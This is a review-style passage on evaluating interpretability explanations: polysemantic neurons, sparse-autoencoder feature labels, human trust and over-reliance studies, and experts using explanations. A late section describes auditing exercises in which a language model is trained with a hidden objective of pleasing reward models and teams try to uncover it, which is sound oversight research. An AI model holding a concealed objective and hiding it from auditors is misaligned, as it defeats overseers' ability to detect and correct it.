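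### One neuron with three meanings

In the classic demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model from Google, and read the ones that activated a given neuron most strongly. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date. In novels, they described people pulling things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each set supports a clear label, and someone who saw only one set would have no reason to doubt its label.

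To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that strongly activated a neuron, but in only 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences, so the strongly activating sentences did have something in common. But both also found a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets that strongly activated a random direction, which BERT has no particular reason to use. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The samples were small, but they show that a clear pattern in one set of examples is weak evidence that a direction has a meaning.

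Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mostly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, and sentences with similar content lie close together. Suppose each sentence has two coordinates, and the first is the neuron's activation. Questions about songs lie near (5, 9), at the edge of the Quora region, and sentences with dates lie near (5, 1), at the edge of the Wikipedia region. Each group has the highest first coordinate in its collection, so it tops that collection's list of most activating sentences. The neuron's activation is about 5 for both groups, so it doesn't distinguish songs from dates.

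Looking only at very strong activations would not reliably solve this problem. When the researchers compared datasets in pairs, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in 38% of cases. They recommend testing any proposed meaning on several datasets.

### Features found by comparing two kinds of text

Sparse autoencoders should help if the problem is that neurons are polysemantic, but the choice of text still matters. Researchers often look for the features behind an ability by comparing text that shows it with text that doesn't. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined "reasoning features" chosen this way. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that were most active on step-by-step reasoning compared with ordinary web text. Words such as "wait" and "therefore" are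 also more common in reasoning text, so a feature that responds only to one of these words could make the list.

The researchers inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or phrases into the web text. Across 22 combinations, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. Those figures include small effects, and in the combination with 45%, only 23% of features responded strongly.

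Gemini 3 Pro then tried to refute the reasoning label for 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, it proposed a pattern that the feature might detect, wrote texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning to remove the pattern. None of the 248 features passed this test. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down", whether or not any reasoning followed.

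Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, a strict standard that many useful labels might fail. The result also leaves open whether a model represents reasoning across many features at once. But it does show that being active on reasoning text is a poor basis for labeling a feature "reasoning".

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose an activation has one part of size 1 for the word "wait" and 100 parts of size 0.1 for everything that varies from one argument to the next. Both groups are equally large in total, because 100 × 0.1² = 1². Suppose also that the autoencoder has a separate direction, at right angles to the others, for each part. With the penalty λ · Σ |zⱼ|, the best code for a part of size hⱼ is

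zⱼ = max(hⱼ − λ/2, 0)

If λ is 0.4, the penalty subtracts 0.2 from every part. The part for "wait" is still 0.8 and the other 100 all fall to zero, so the code represents the word but not the argument. A real autoencoder learns its directions and might find one that many arguments share, so this example gives reason to suspect that it would lose the argument too, but doesn't prove it.

Features can also work less well outside the data where researchers found them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered. The best ones reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on the original kind of question, compared with 0.9 for a linear classifier trained on the activations. On other datasets their accuracy varied greatly, and on two of them only a few of the top features did well. The linear classifier also did badly on one of those two,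 so the problem isn't specific to sparse autoencoders.

The labels may be more stable than those for BERT's neurons. When van der Ben and colleagues drew examples from four collections, the labels stayed similar in meaning even though their scores changed a great deal. This is some evidence against a complete change of meaning like neuron 221's, though a general measure of similarity could miss a difference that matters to a reader. The choice of collection also limited which features the researchers could study. In one model, 258 of the sampled features had at least one activating example in the Pile, a large mixed collection, but only 215 had one in Wikipedia.

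### The cases a feature misses

A page of activating examples shows where a feature is active but leaves out everything the feature missed. Suppose a company runs a feature labeled "harmful requests" on 10,000 messages, 1,000 of which are harmful requests.

| | Feature active | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 200 | 800 |
| Harmless message | 10 | 8,990 |

Of the 210 messages that activate the feature, 200 (95%) are harmful requests. Someone who reads 20 of these messages will see about 19 harmful requests and find the label convincing. But the feature activates on only 200 of the 1,000 harmful requests, or 20%. A message that doesn't activate it is only slightly less likely to be harmful, because 800 of those 9,790 messages (8.2%) are harmful, compared with 10% of all messages.

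A detection score would barely reflect the problem. A scorer that applied the label perfectly would accept 95% of the activating messages and reject the 92% of non-activating messages that are harmless. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.94, which is excellent, even though the feature misses four out of five cases.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests how often features fail to activate on relevant text. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 activating examples, each cut to a short passage around the activating token. GPT-4.1-mini then used these examples to write ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. For a feature that responds to watermelons, the new texts would mention watermelons in other settings, and a sensitive feature would activate on nearly all of them.

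Most features did well. In an autoencoder with about a million features, 1,347 of those tested had labels that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. By this measure, under 2% of the high-scoring features are as bad as the one in the example, but a reader couldn't identify them from their examples or scores.

A low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable texts. To check this, annotators, including at least one of the authors, judged 62 new texts that had failed to activate the feature. They saw these mixed with 24 real activating examples and 16 texts written for other features, without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. So the low sensitivity was usually due to the features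 rather than unsuitable texts.

Sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million, so the share of missed texts roughly doubled. Smaller autoencoders of seven designs showed the same trend. One likely cause is that larger autoencoders have more specialised features, which activate in place of broader ones. A reader can't tell from the label "mathematics" that a separate feature activates on algebra instead.

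Tian and colleagues excluded rare features from the comparison, along with those that stopped responding when the examples were shortened. This removed 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. The excluded features could be more or less sensitive than the rest.

These averages probably understate the problem for someone who relies on labels, because the new texts imitate a feature's examples, and a label is often broader than the examples. If a feature responds only to plural nouns in algebra, texts modelled on its examples will also be about algebra, and the feature can score 1.0. But someone who reads only the label "plural nouns" will expect it to respond to "dogs" as well. In early trials, Tian and colleagues similarly found that when they gave GPT-4.1-mini an automated description along with the examples, its texts were less likely to activate the feature, apparently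 because some descriptions were too general.

Labels written by people can be just as incomplete. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed 722 features that human annotators had labelled for an earlier project. The annotators had used only 235 different labels, and had given 101 features the label "plural nouns". Their separate notes were more precise, saying that some of these features activate on plural nouns in algebra and others on plural nouns in scientific text. Some of the repetition is reasonable, since a model may represent plural nouns at several layers. But users of a program that keeps only the labels can't tell which plural nouns activate which feature.

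### Conclusions that the explanation doesn't support

These studies examined latent features but didn't test what ordinary readers conclude from an explanation. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this with decision trees and logistic regression, which are simple models without latent features. The researchers chose them because explanations of such models can be exactly right, so an unfaithful explanation couldn't account for a reader's false belief.

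The participants were 200 crowd workers in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They read about a model that predicts a person's risk of disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each measurement is to the model overall
- a map of how one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary
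- a counterfactual, describing a change that would alter the prediction
- the model itself, as a tree or an equation

For each explanation, participants judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, the bar chart showed how important each measurement was but not the direction of its effect, so participants could not infer from it whether a higher BMI and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. The map showed the effects of two measurements, but not whether they mattered more than the other five.

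In the table, the percentages marked "about" are calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

| Explanation | Correct on stated information | Correct on unstated information |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

With every explanation except the counterfactual, people answered questions about unstated information correctly less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing among the three answers. They also read the most into the two explanations they understood best.

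Confusion may explain part of this pattern. Confused people may choose "cannot infer", which is wrong for stated information and right for unstated information. The counterfactual could then look less misleading just because it was harder to follow. But if this were the main reason, the people who did worst on stated information should have done best on unstated information, and Xuan and colleagues found no significant difference between them. The statements also differed across explanations, so small gaps between explanations mean little.

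Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On stated information, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong, for all four explanations. On unstated information, people who were wrong were more confident for the importance chart and the model itself, and the other two explanations showed no significant difference. Some of this may come from the answer options, because "cannot infer" itself expresses doubt. Even so, a reader's confidence did not help in recognising when they had gone beyond the explanation. Confidence can also mislead with latent features, as it did for the people who were most confident about DINOv2's features and worst at locating them.

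The same design would work well for labels. Readers could see the label "harmful requests" with some activating examples and judge whether the feature activates on most harmful requests and whether it makes the model refuse them. The correct answer to both questions would be "cannot infer".

### Text that raises understanding and trust

Many people find charts and heatmaps hard to read, and a language model can explain them in words. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested how this affects readers. The 128 participants saw explanations of seven models, with each explanation shown once alone and once with added text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations included a SHAP chart for a patient's risk of death and a heatmap of a possible fault on a circuit board. None of the explanations described a latent feature. After each one, participants rated from 1 to 5 their agreement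 that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

With the text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which splits the rise in trust into a part that goes along with the rise in understanding and a part that doesn't. It uses each person's average ratings and gives

0.351 × 0.682 + 0.016 = 0.255

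Almost all of the rise in trust went along with people's feeling that they understood the model better. That feeling rose by 0.351 points, and each extra point was associated with 0.682 more points of trust, which gives an indirect effect of 0.239 (95% confidence interval 0.115 to 0.380). The direct effect, the remaining 0.016 points of the rise, was not significantly different from zero.

Neither rating measures correctness. Someone who misread the SHAP chart and believed a wrong prediction could have given the top score for both. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit either a real gain in understanding or an illusion of one. They also did not vary understanding separately from the text. If fluent text just made a good impression, it might have raised both ratings, and the analysis would have looked the same.

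The text also did more than describe the charts. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to mention relevant improvements in accuracy and to present the explanation as a decision-support tool. According to the text for the circuit board, such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. That result is a good reason to trust a system but doesn't explain how it works, yet felt understanding rose most in this case, by 0.53 points.

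People spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be due to chance. The text had six parts, so many readers may have skimmed it or read it instead of studying the chart.

The effect on ratings is fairly robust. It was similar among the 75 people who passed every attention and honesty check, and in an earlier sample of 63 people who read text by GPT-4o. It was larger among people who rarely used explanation tools, who may be the least able to notice a mistake in the text. This matters for natural language autoencoders, whose explanations can be fluent even when most of their details are false.

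### Why measures of trust disagree

Rong and colleagues found that studies measure trust either by asking people, usually with a questionnaire, or by observing how often people agree with the model. Results were mixed on whether explanations increase trust. One reason may be that trust has several components, which they describe as confidence in the model's accuracy, comfort with understanding and using it, and willingness to let it decide. An explanation can increase one of these and reduce another. If a heatmap shows that a model sometimes relies on the wrong part of an X-ray, a doctor may feel more comfortable using the model, because its mistakes are easier to spot, but less willing to let it decide alone.

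Confidence ratings, such as those Xuan and colleagues collected, record how sure people are of their own answers. An auditor who is certain that a feature tracks the customer's postcode may be very confident in the explanation but trust the bank's model less because of it.

How often people agree with a model depends heavily on what they would have answered without it. In an invented example, two readers each agree with a model on 80 of 100 cases. The first would have given the model's answer alone in 70 cases, and switches to it in 10 of the other 30. The second would have given the model's answer alone in only 40 cases, and switches to it in 40 of the other 60. Despite the same agreement rate, the first reader switched in 33% of disagreements and the second in 67%.

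A trust questionnaire and an agreement rate can give different results in the same study. An explanation might persuade a reader that the model is excellent, which raises the trust rating, but barely change how often the reader agrees with the model because they already agreed on most cases.

### Explanations and over-reliance

Most of the experiments on over-reliance that Truss and colleagues review concern general explanations, not latent features. They cite a meta-analysis that found explanations improved people's performance on average, though the effect varied with the type of explanation, the task and people's expertise. Over-reliance can increase even when average performance improves. If explanations lead people to accept more of a model's answers and the model is usually right, most of the additional answers they accept may be correct.

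Truss and colleagues also describe research in which wrong explanations did harm even when the model's advice was correct. People inferred faulty ways of reasoning from the explanations and kept using them after they stopped working with the model. A study that counted only accepted and rejected outputs would have found appropriate reliance, because people were right to accept the advice. It would have missed the harm to decisions they later made alone. For example, a wrong label beside a correct diagnosis could teach a medical student to look for the wrong sign.

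Mishra and colleagues found that adding detail does not reliably solve the problem. Making people think before they accept an answer is more promising. Truss and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which reported that such steps, called cognitive forcing functions, can reduce over-reliance. Truss and colleagues recommend that, when the stakes are high, developers also evaluate explanations with comprehension checks, tests of whether people notice errors, and measures of what people do.

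Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits and adding a second explanation that covers what the first leaves out. The example feature's label could read "harmful requests: 95% of activations correct, 20% of harmful requests caught". This would give readers the 20% figure, which the activating examples don't show. They did not test whether such statements stop people from over-reading, and people may ignore them, as they often ignore warnings. But the statement would at least prevent a misreading that even a careful reader can't avoid when the label says only "harmful requests".

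## Whether explanations help reviewers find biases and errors

A reviewer can misread part of an explanation and still catch a model's mistake. For example, a doctor might overestimate how much a heatmap reveals but notice that it highlights the wrong lung. To test whether explanations help reviewers catch mistakes, researchers need to know the right answer and have a comparison group that works without the explanation, but few studies of latent features meet both conditions.

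### Two invented animals

Sixt and colleagues knew the right answer because they generated every image themselves. Their dataset, Two4Two, contains two kinds of animal, each built from eight blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs tucked in towards the middle of its body, and Stretchy has that pair pushed outwards. The legs' position runs from 0 to 1, with Peekies between 0 and 0.52 and Stretchies between 0.48 and 1. Leg position doesn't distinguish the animals in the narrow overlap, so the researchers made Peekies there more often blue and Stretchies more often red. Colour gradually became random away from the overlap. Most Peekies well outside the overlap had cubic blocks and most Stretchies well outside it had rounded ones, but block shape was random around the overlap, so it didn't help to tell the animals apart there. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the kind of animal.

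A network doesn't necessarily learn every pattern in its training data. Sixt and colleagues therefore changed one attribute at a time and recorded how often the classifier's answer changed. They also calculated how much of the variation in its score a linear fit explained (R²).

| Attribute | Answers changed | R² | Correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 0.93 | Relevant |
| Animal's colour | 7.1% | 0.75 | Relevant |
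| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 | Relevant |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.01 | Irrelevant |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0.00 | Irrelevant |

Bending the animal changed the classifier's answer almost as often as changing the shape of its blocks did. But changing the shape moved the score in a fairly consistent direction, while bending could raise or lower it. Someone who marked posture as relevant was wrong by this standard of consistency, but the mistake was reasonable.

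In the main experiment, 240 crowd workers with academic degrees watched three tutorial videos, studied 50 images and marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and each correct answer earned a £0.40 bonus. Each person saw one of three displays. The baseline used no explanation method and sorted images into five columns by the classifier's output, from very high certainty of a Peeky to very high certainty of a Stretchy. The counterfactual display used images generated by the invertible network, and each row showed one animal changing as the score changed. The concept display showed directions that a program had found in the network's activations, with the matching regions highlighted in example images.

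Sixt and colleagues analysed the answers of 192 people.

| Attribute | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal's colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background colour | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Overall | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The overall advantage of counterfactuals over sorted images could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). It is even more doubtful because the researchers excluded more people from the counterfactual group. After reading people's written answers, they removed anyone who had copied and pasted or had seriously misunderstood the task, which was 18 of the 80 people who saw counterfactuals and 9 of the 80 who saw sorted images. If the excluded people had been kept in and had all guessed, both groups would have scored about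 77%.

The averages are similar, but the results differ in two ways, probably for the same reason. People found the colour bias more often with counterfactuals (p = 0.033). In the sorted images, both colours appear in every column because colour is random for most animals. Many participants expected a relevant attribute to fit every image, and most of those who reasoned this way missed the bias. One concluded that colour didn't matter because there were blue Stretchies as well as blue Peekies. A counterfactual starts with a single animal and changes its colour as the score changes, so a person can see the link without thinking about probabilities.

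The same sensitivity to change misled people about the background. Sixt and colleagues trained a separate network to measure each attribute along the rows of counterfactuals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the animal's colour changed by 0.44 on average and the background by only 0.045. In their written answers, 29 people said they saw no change in the background, while 21 noticed one. Those who noticed were more likely to be wrong about its relevance, since 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant, while nine dismissed the change as too small to matter.

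The researchers had not planned these tests of single attributes in advance, though they corrected for the number of tests. They recommend developing counterfactuals that change only what is relevant. Alternatively, a program could print the size of each change beside the row, but it can measure only attributes that someone has already thought of, and a reviewer looking for an unknown bias may not know which ones to list.

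### Whether the concepts failed or the readers did

People who saw concepts were right only 32% of the time. Guessing should have been right about 50% of the time, so the display seems to have misled them. More than 80% marked the background as relevant, and about two thirds marked colour and shape as irrelevant.

Even a reader who understood one of the concepts perfectly would have learned little about how the classifier decides. Sixt and colleagues extracted ten directions from a middle layer of the network and showed the five that correlated most with the output. Those correlations were between 0.21 and 0.34, so each concept accounted for only about 4% to 12% of the variation in the classifier's score (the square of the correlation).

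The display also suited the task badly because it highlights regions, and an animal's colour, shape and posture all occupy the same region. One participant complained that every image had at least the whole animal highlighted, when a concept about legs should have picked out only the legs and part of the spine. Nobody in the study saw concepts closely tied to the output, so the result doesn't show whether the concepts were bad or the participants were unable to use them.

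*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) tested whether explanations help people notice a bias in an image classifier. The classifier, deliberately trained badly to distinguish huskies from wolves, predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. Before seeing explanations, more than a third of the participants trusted it, and a little less than half mentioned snow as something it might be using. Trust dropped substantially after they saw which parts of the images it relied on. Snow is an easy bias to show this way because it has a familiar name and occupies its own part of the image.

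*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) turned this task into a stricter test. People study images together with the classifier's answers and an explanation, then predict its answers on new images without any explanation. A method's utility is

utility = average accuracy after training with explanations / average accuracy after training without them

A score above 1 means the explanations taught people something they could apply to new cases. Two later studies used this test on concepts, and both included CRAFT, a method that breaks the activations for many image crops into a few directions and estimates how much each one affects the output. *CRAFT* (2022) introduced the method and reported the first results. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested CRAFT again and compared it with a new method, which starts from a few features that are enough to reproduce the classifier's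 answer. This method then blurs parts of the image and accepts a region as the explanation of a feature only if blurring it switches the feature off.

The table gives average accuracy on huskies and wolves, with utility in brackets. ACE, an older method, groups image segments that the network represents similarly.

| Explanation during training | *CRAFT* | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% (1.00) | 68% (1.00) |
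| Grad-CAM heatmap | 82% (1.34) | Not tested |
| ACE concepts | 71% (1.15) | 69% (1.01) |
| CRAFT concepts | 94% (1.53) | 61% (0.89) |
| VisionLogic concepts | Not tested | 85% (1.25) |

In each study, at least one kind of concept helped people a great deal, so untrained readers can use concepts to discover what a classifier relies on. This makes it more likely that the problem in the Two4Two study came from those particular concepts and how they were displayed.

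CRAFT's concepts raised accuracy by 33 percentage points in one study and lowered it by 8 in the other, which is hard to reconcile. Geng and colleagues adapted the datasets and regenerated all the explanations, so the images and concepts may have been less clear. They also split their 465 participants across five conditions and three tasks, leaving about 31 people in each group. In both studies the researchers' own method performed best, so an independent team would have to repeat the comparison to establish how well either method works.

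Neither study found a method that helped people understand a classifier's mistakes. On a task designed to test this, using red foxes and kit foxes, CRAFT scored 0.87 in its original study and VisionLogic scored 0.98, so people did at least as well without an explanation. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* found that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier's output, and suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The 32% score for concepts on Two4Two is consistent with this.

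Choosing between two models is an easier task. In *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2023), 24 people compared a biased classifier of cats and dogs with a less biased one by looking at image parts that a program had picked out for each. They chose the model that seemed to highlight only the parts that matter, without knowing that the test was about bias. Over eight comparisons, 77% of their answers favoured the less biased model, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement on each comparison ranged from 14 of the 24 people to all of them. This could help someone choose which of two models to deploy, but a reviewer usually has only one model.

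### Fraud analysts

Knowing that a classifier relies on snow is useful before anyone deploys it. After deployment, reviewers more often have to decide whether a particular answer is wrong. The best-controlled experiments on this task come from fraud detection, where analysts check online purchases that a model rates as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. The model was a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Its inputs were named columns, so the explanations did not describe latent features, but they used SHAP, which others have applied to autoencoders.

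Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three professional analysts review real transactions, half of them fraudulent. With only the transaction details, the analysts were right 62.0% of the time. When they also saw the model's risk score, they were faster but right only 51.0% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Adding explanations to the score raised accuracy to between 56.5% and 59.7%, depending on the method. This improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant, and the analysts did at least as well with only the transaction details.

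*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) ran a more realistic version of the experiment with the same analysts. About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work, and analysts could pass a suspicious case to a senior colleague. The analysts reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. Two conditions used fake explanations, one listing randomly chosen columns and the other listing columns that could not matter, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

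The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost money, which they call percent dollar regret:

regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue from perfect decisions

They counted an approved legitimate order as four times its value, because the customer is likely to return. Blocking such an order costs 0.8 times its value, and approving a fraudulent one costs three times its value. If an analyst reviews nine legitimate orders and one fraudulent one, each for $100, perfect decisions would be worth 9 × $400 = $3,600. Either mistake leaves accuracy at 90%, but blocking one legitimate order loses $80, a regret of 2.2%, while approving the fraud loses $300, a regret of 8.3%.

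| What the analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per case | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Risk score added | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random columns | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
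| Score and irrelevant columns | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The risk score made reviewers faster, but adding explanations slowed them down somewhat without improving their decisions. None of the differences in regret was significant. Accuracy is a poor measure here because approving every transaction would be right about 85% of the time and catch no fraud. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it, had the highest accuracy but also the highest regret.

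Explanations did raise the analysts' confidence. The analysts said they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Fake explanations did not raise confidence, and the analysts rated the information they contained as much worse. The analysts could evidently tell a sensible explanation from nonsense, but their decisions were about equally good with either. Practice can't fully explain the higher confidence, because the fake explanations came last, when confidence was lower again.

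With only three analysts, a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the model may pick up the same signals as the analysts, who could already see much of the information the explanations pointed to. An explanation of a latent feature might help more if it revealed a pattern across many columns that an analyst would miss, but neither experiment tested this.

### Radiologists and false findings

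Cohen and colleagues tested Latent Shift, their method for animating a change in an X-ray, on two radiologists with two and twelve years of experience. One has the same initials as a co-author, so the radiologists may not have been neutral. They rated their confidence in 240 findings that a classifier had made on chest X-rays, half of which were false. They rated each finding twice on a scale from 1 to 5, once with three standard heatmaps and once with the animation and a heatmap made from it. A helpful explanation should raise confidence in correct findings and lower it in false ones.

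With the animation, confidence was 0.15 points higher for correct findings (p = 0.01) and 0.04 points higher for false findings, though the second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.57). Cohen and colleagues had expected lower confidence in false findings and say the result raises concerns about overconfidence.

Confidence rose by 0.11 points more for correct findings than for incorrect ones, so the radiologists may have become slightly better at telling them apart. Only one of the two changes is significant, but that doesn't show that the changes differ from each other. Each average comes from 240 ratings with a standard deviation of about 1. If those ratings were independent, the difference of 0.11 would have a standard error of about 0.09, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

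*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short paper on the same readings, gives results for the two conditions where the method helped most. Each of the six conditions had the same number of findings, so the average for the other four can be calculated from these results and the overall figures.

| Condition | Correct findings | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
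| Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | +0.23 | −0.03 |
| Other four, average | about +0.1 | about +0.1 |
| All six | +0.15 | +0.04 |

For the other four conditions, the animation made the radiologists slightly more confident in both correct and false findings. The results for mass are more encouraging, plausibly because the classifier sometimes mistook a port (a small device implanted under the skin for giving drugs) for a mass, and the animation made the mistake obvious by shrinking the port. However, each condition had only 20 correct and 20 false findings, and the best two of six conditions will usually look better than they are.

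One radiologist also noticed a possible bias. The classifier seemed to report pneumothorax, or air around the lung, just because the patient had a chest tube. Doctors insert these tubes to treat pneumothorax, so a classifier that detects tubes will often be right about patients already being treated and may miss those who most need treatment. Other evidence supports the suspicion. On X-rays where experts had outlined the pneumothorax, the regions that the various methods highlighted overlapped with the outlines by at most 3%, although the classifier identified the condition reasonably well. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the images were too small to show the fine signs at the edge of the lung.

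We can't credit Latent Shift with much of this discovery, because the radiologist wrote that the classifier struggled with pneumothorax under both kinds of explanation. Anyone who knows why patients have chest tubes might also have suspected the same from the false findings alone. Cohen and colleagues could have tested the idea by removing the tube from an image and running the classifier again.

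The study had no condition in which the radiologists saw only the X-ray and the finding, so it can't show whether either explanation was better than none. The heatmaps might have helped the radiologists or made them overconfident before the animation added its small effect. The radiologists also didn't have to accept or reject a finding, so a rise of 0.15 points might not have changed any diagnosis.

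### Warranty claims and journal entries

Studies in which people review an autoencoder's output on business records are even less controlled. Antwarg and colleagues applied their SHAP method to 15,000 warranty claims at a large car manufacturer, with 1,000 columns per claim. Their autoencoder flagged 114 claims with unusually large reconstruction errors. The company's experts received the list, with a coloured table for each claim showing which columns had contributed to the anomaly, and had to decide which claims to investigate further.

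In interviews afterwards, four experts said the tables showed them clearly where to start and helped more with complicated claims than with ordinary ones. They needed a day to get used to the display. Antwarg and colleagues add that in over 85% of the claims, the first one to three columns explained why the claim was anomalous. The autoencoder also found irregularities that the company's existing rules had missed.

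That last result is a good reason to use the autoencoder, but it isn't evidence that the explanations help. The 85% figure shows that the explanations were usually plausible, not that they helped the experts find real errors more often or more quickly than the list of flagged claims alone would have. Antwarg and colleagues could have tested this by leaving out the tables for a random half of the 114 claims. The explanations may not have helped, since the fraud analysts also found explanations informative but made no better decisions with them.

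In *XAI in the Audit Domain*, Gnoss, Schultz and Tropmann-Frick (2022) asked auditors about an autoencoder that flags unusual journal entries, the individual records in a company's accounts. They used 6,643 entries from a food company's domestic revenue account. To explain the autoencoder, they trained three other models to predict which entries it would flag: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, which they explained with SHAP. They then ranked an entry's attributes by their importance to each model.

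Nine auditors ranked the same attributes by their own judgment and rated nine statements from 1 (does not apply at all) to 7 (fully applies). They thought that machine learning was useful in auditing and that it needed explanations. But their average rating was only 3 for the statement that the models' rankings matched their experience. They also said the rankings gave them new ideas, because technical attributes such as the posting key, a code for the type of entry, ranked higher than they had expected.

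A mismatch of this kind could mean that the autoencoder had found a pattern that people overlook, or that the rankings were misleading. The posting key, for example, ranked near the top for the logistic regression and SHAP, but the decision tree did not use it at all. In the logistic regression, one posting key and the mark for a debit entry each multiply the odds of a flag by 12.33, so the two probably mark the same entries. The debit mark was the tree's most important attribute, and once the tree had split on it, that posting key would add nothing. An auditor who saw only the tree would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about posting keys from one who saw only the regression, even if the autoencoder were the same.

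Gnoss and colleagues measured what auditors thought of the explanations, but not whether the explanations helped them find more errors. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026), which covers a more recent system for internal auditors at banks, has the same limitation. It reports that SHAP explanations improved experts' confidence in their decisions and the quality of their documentation. The reported precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.88 are for the program that flags transactions, and would be the same without any explanation. Better documentation helps auditors justify their findings to others, but those findings can still be wrong.

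### Looking for a hidden objective

People who audit a language model often don't know what kind of problem they are looking for. To study this, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and ask auditors to find it. According to *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), these exercises test whether auditors can identify the root cause of a model's behaviour by probing the behaviour, analysing data and using SAE tools.

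*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known exercise with human auditors. They trained a model with a hidden objective of scoring well with reward models, and four teams investigated it without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, using SAE features, the training data and ordinary questioning. The fourth team, which could only question the model, did not find it. Anthropic's AI agents later looked for the same kind of objective with natural language autoencoders.

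Questioning alone was therefore not enough for one team, but the exercise can't show how much the SAE features contributed, because every team that had them also had the training data. Features can help an auditor connect a behaviour with its source. If the model adds chocolate to a recipe, an auditor can see which features are active at that point and look for training documents that activate the same ones. Searching the documents for "chocolate" might find the same ones, but a keyword search would be less useful if the auditor had not yet noticed a telling word or if the behaviour had no obvious keyword.

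The later tests with AI agents suggest that the training data matters more than the SAEs, since searching the data worked well, while agents with SAEs but no training data rarely succeeded. Human researchers may be better than those agents at following up a vague clue from a feature. A study could test this by randomly giving some teams only the data, some only the features and some both. It would need many more than four teams, and each investigation takes a lot of researchers' time.

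The human exercise didn't test how useful features are without the model's training data. This is the more important question for outside auditors, who may not get that data at all.

In the table, each effect is relative to the comparison in the same row.

| Study | Reader | Comparison | Outcome measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixt and colleagues | 133 crowd workers | Counterfactuals against sorted images | Attributes judged correctly | 84.5% against 80.8%, not significant |
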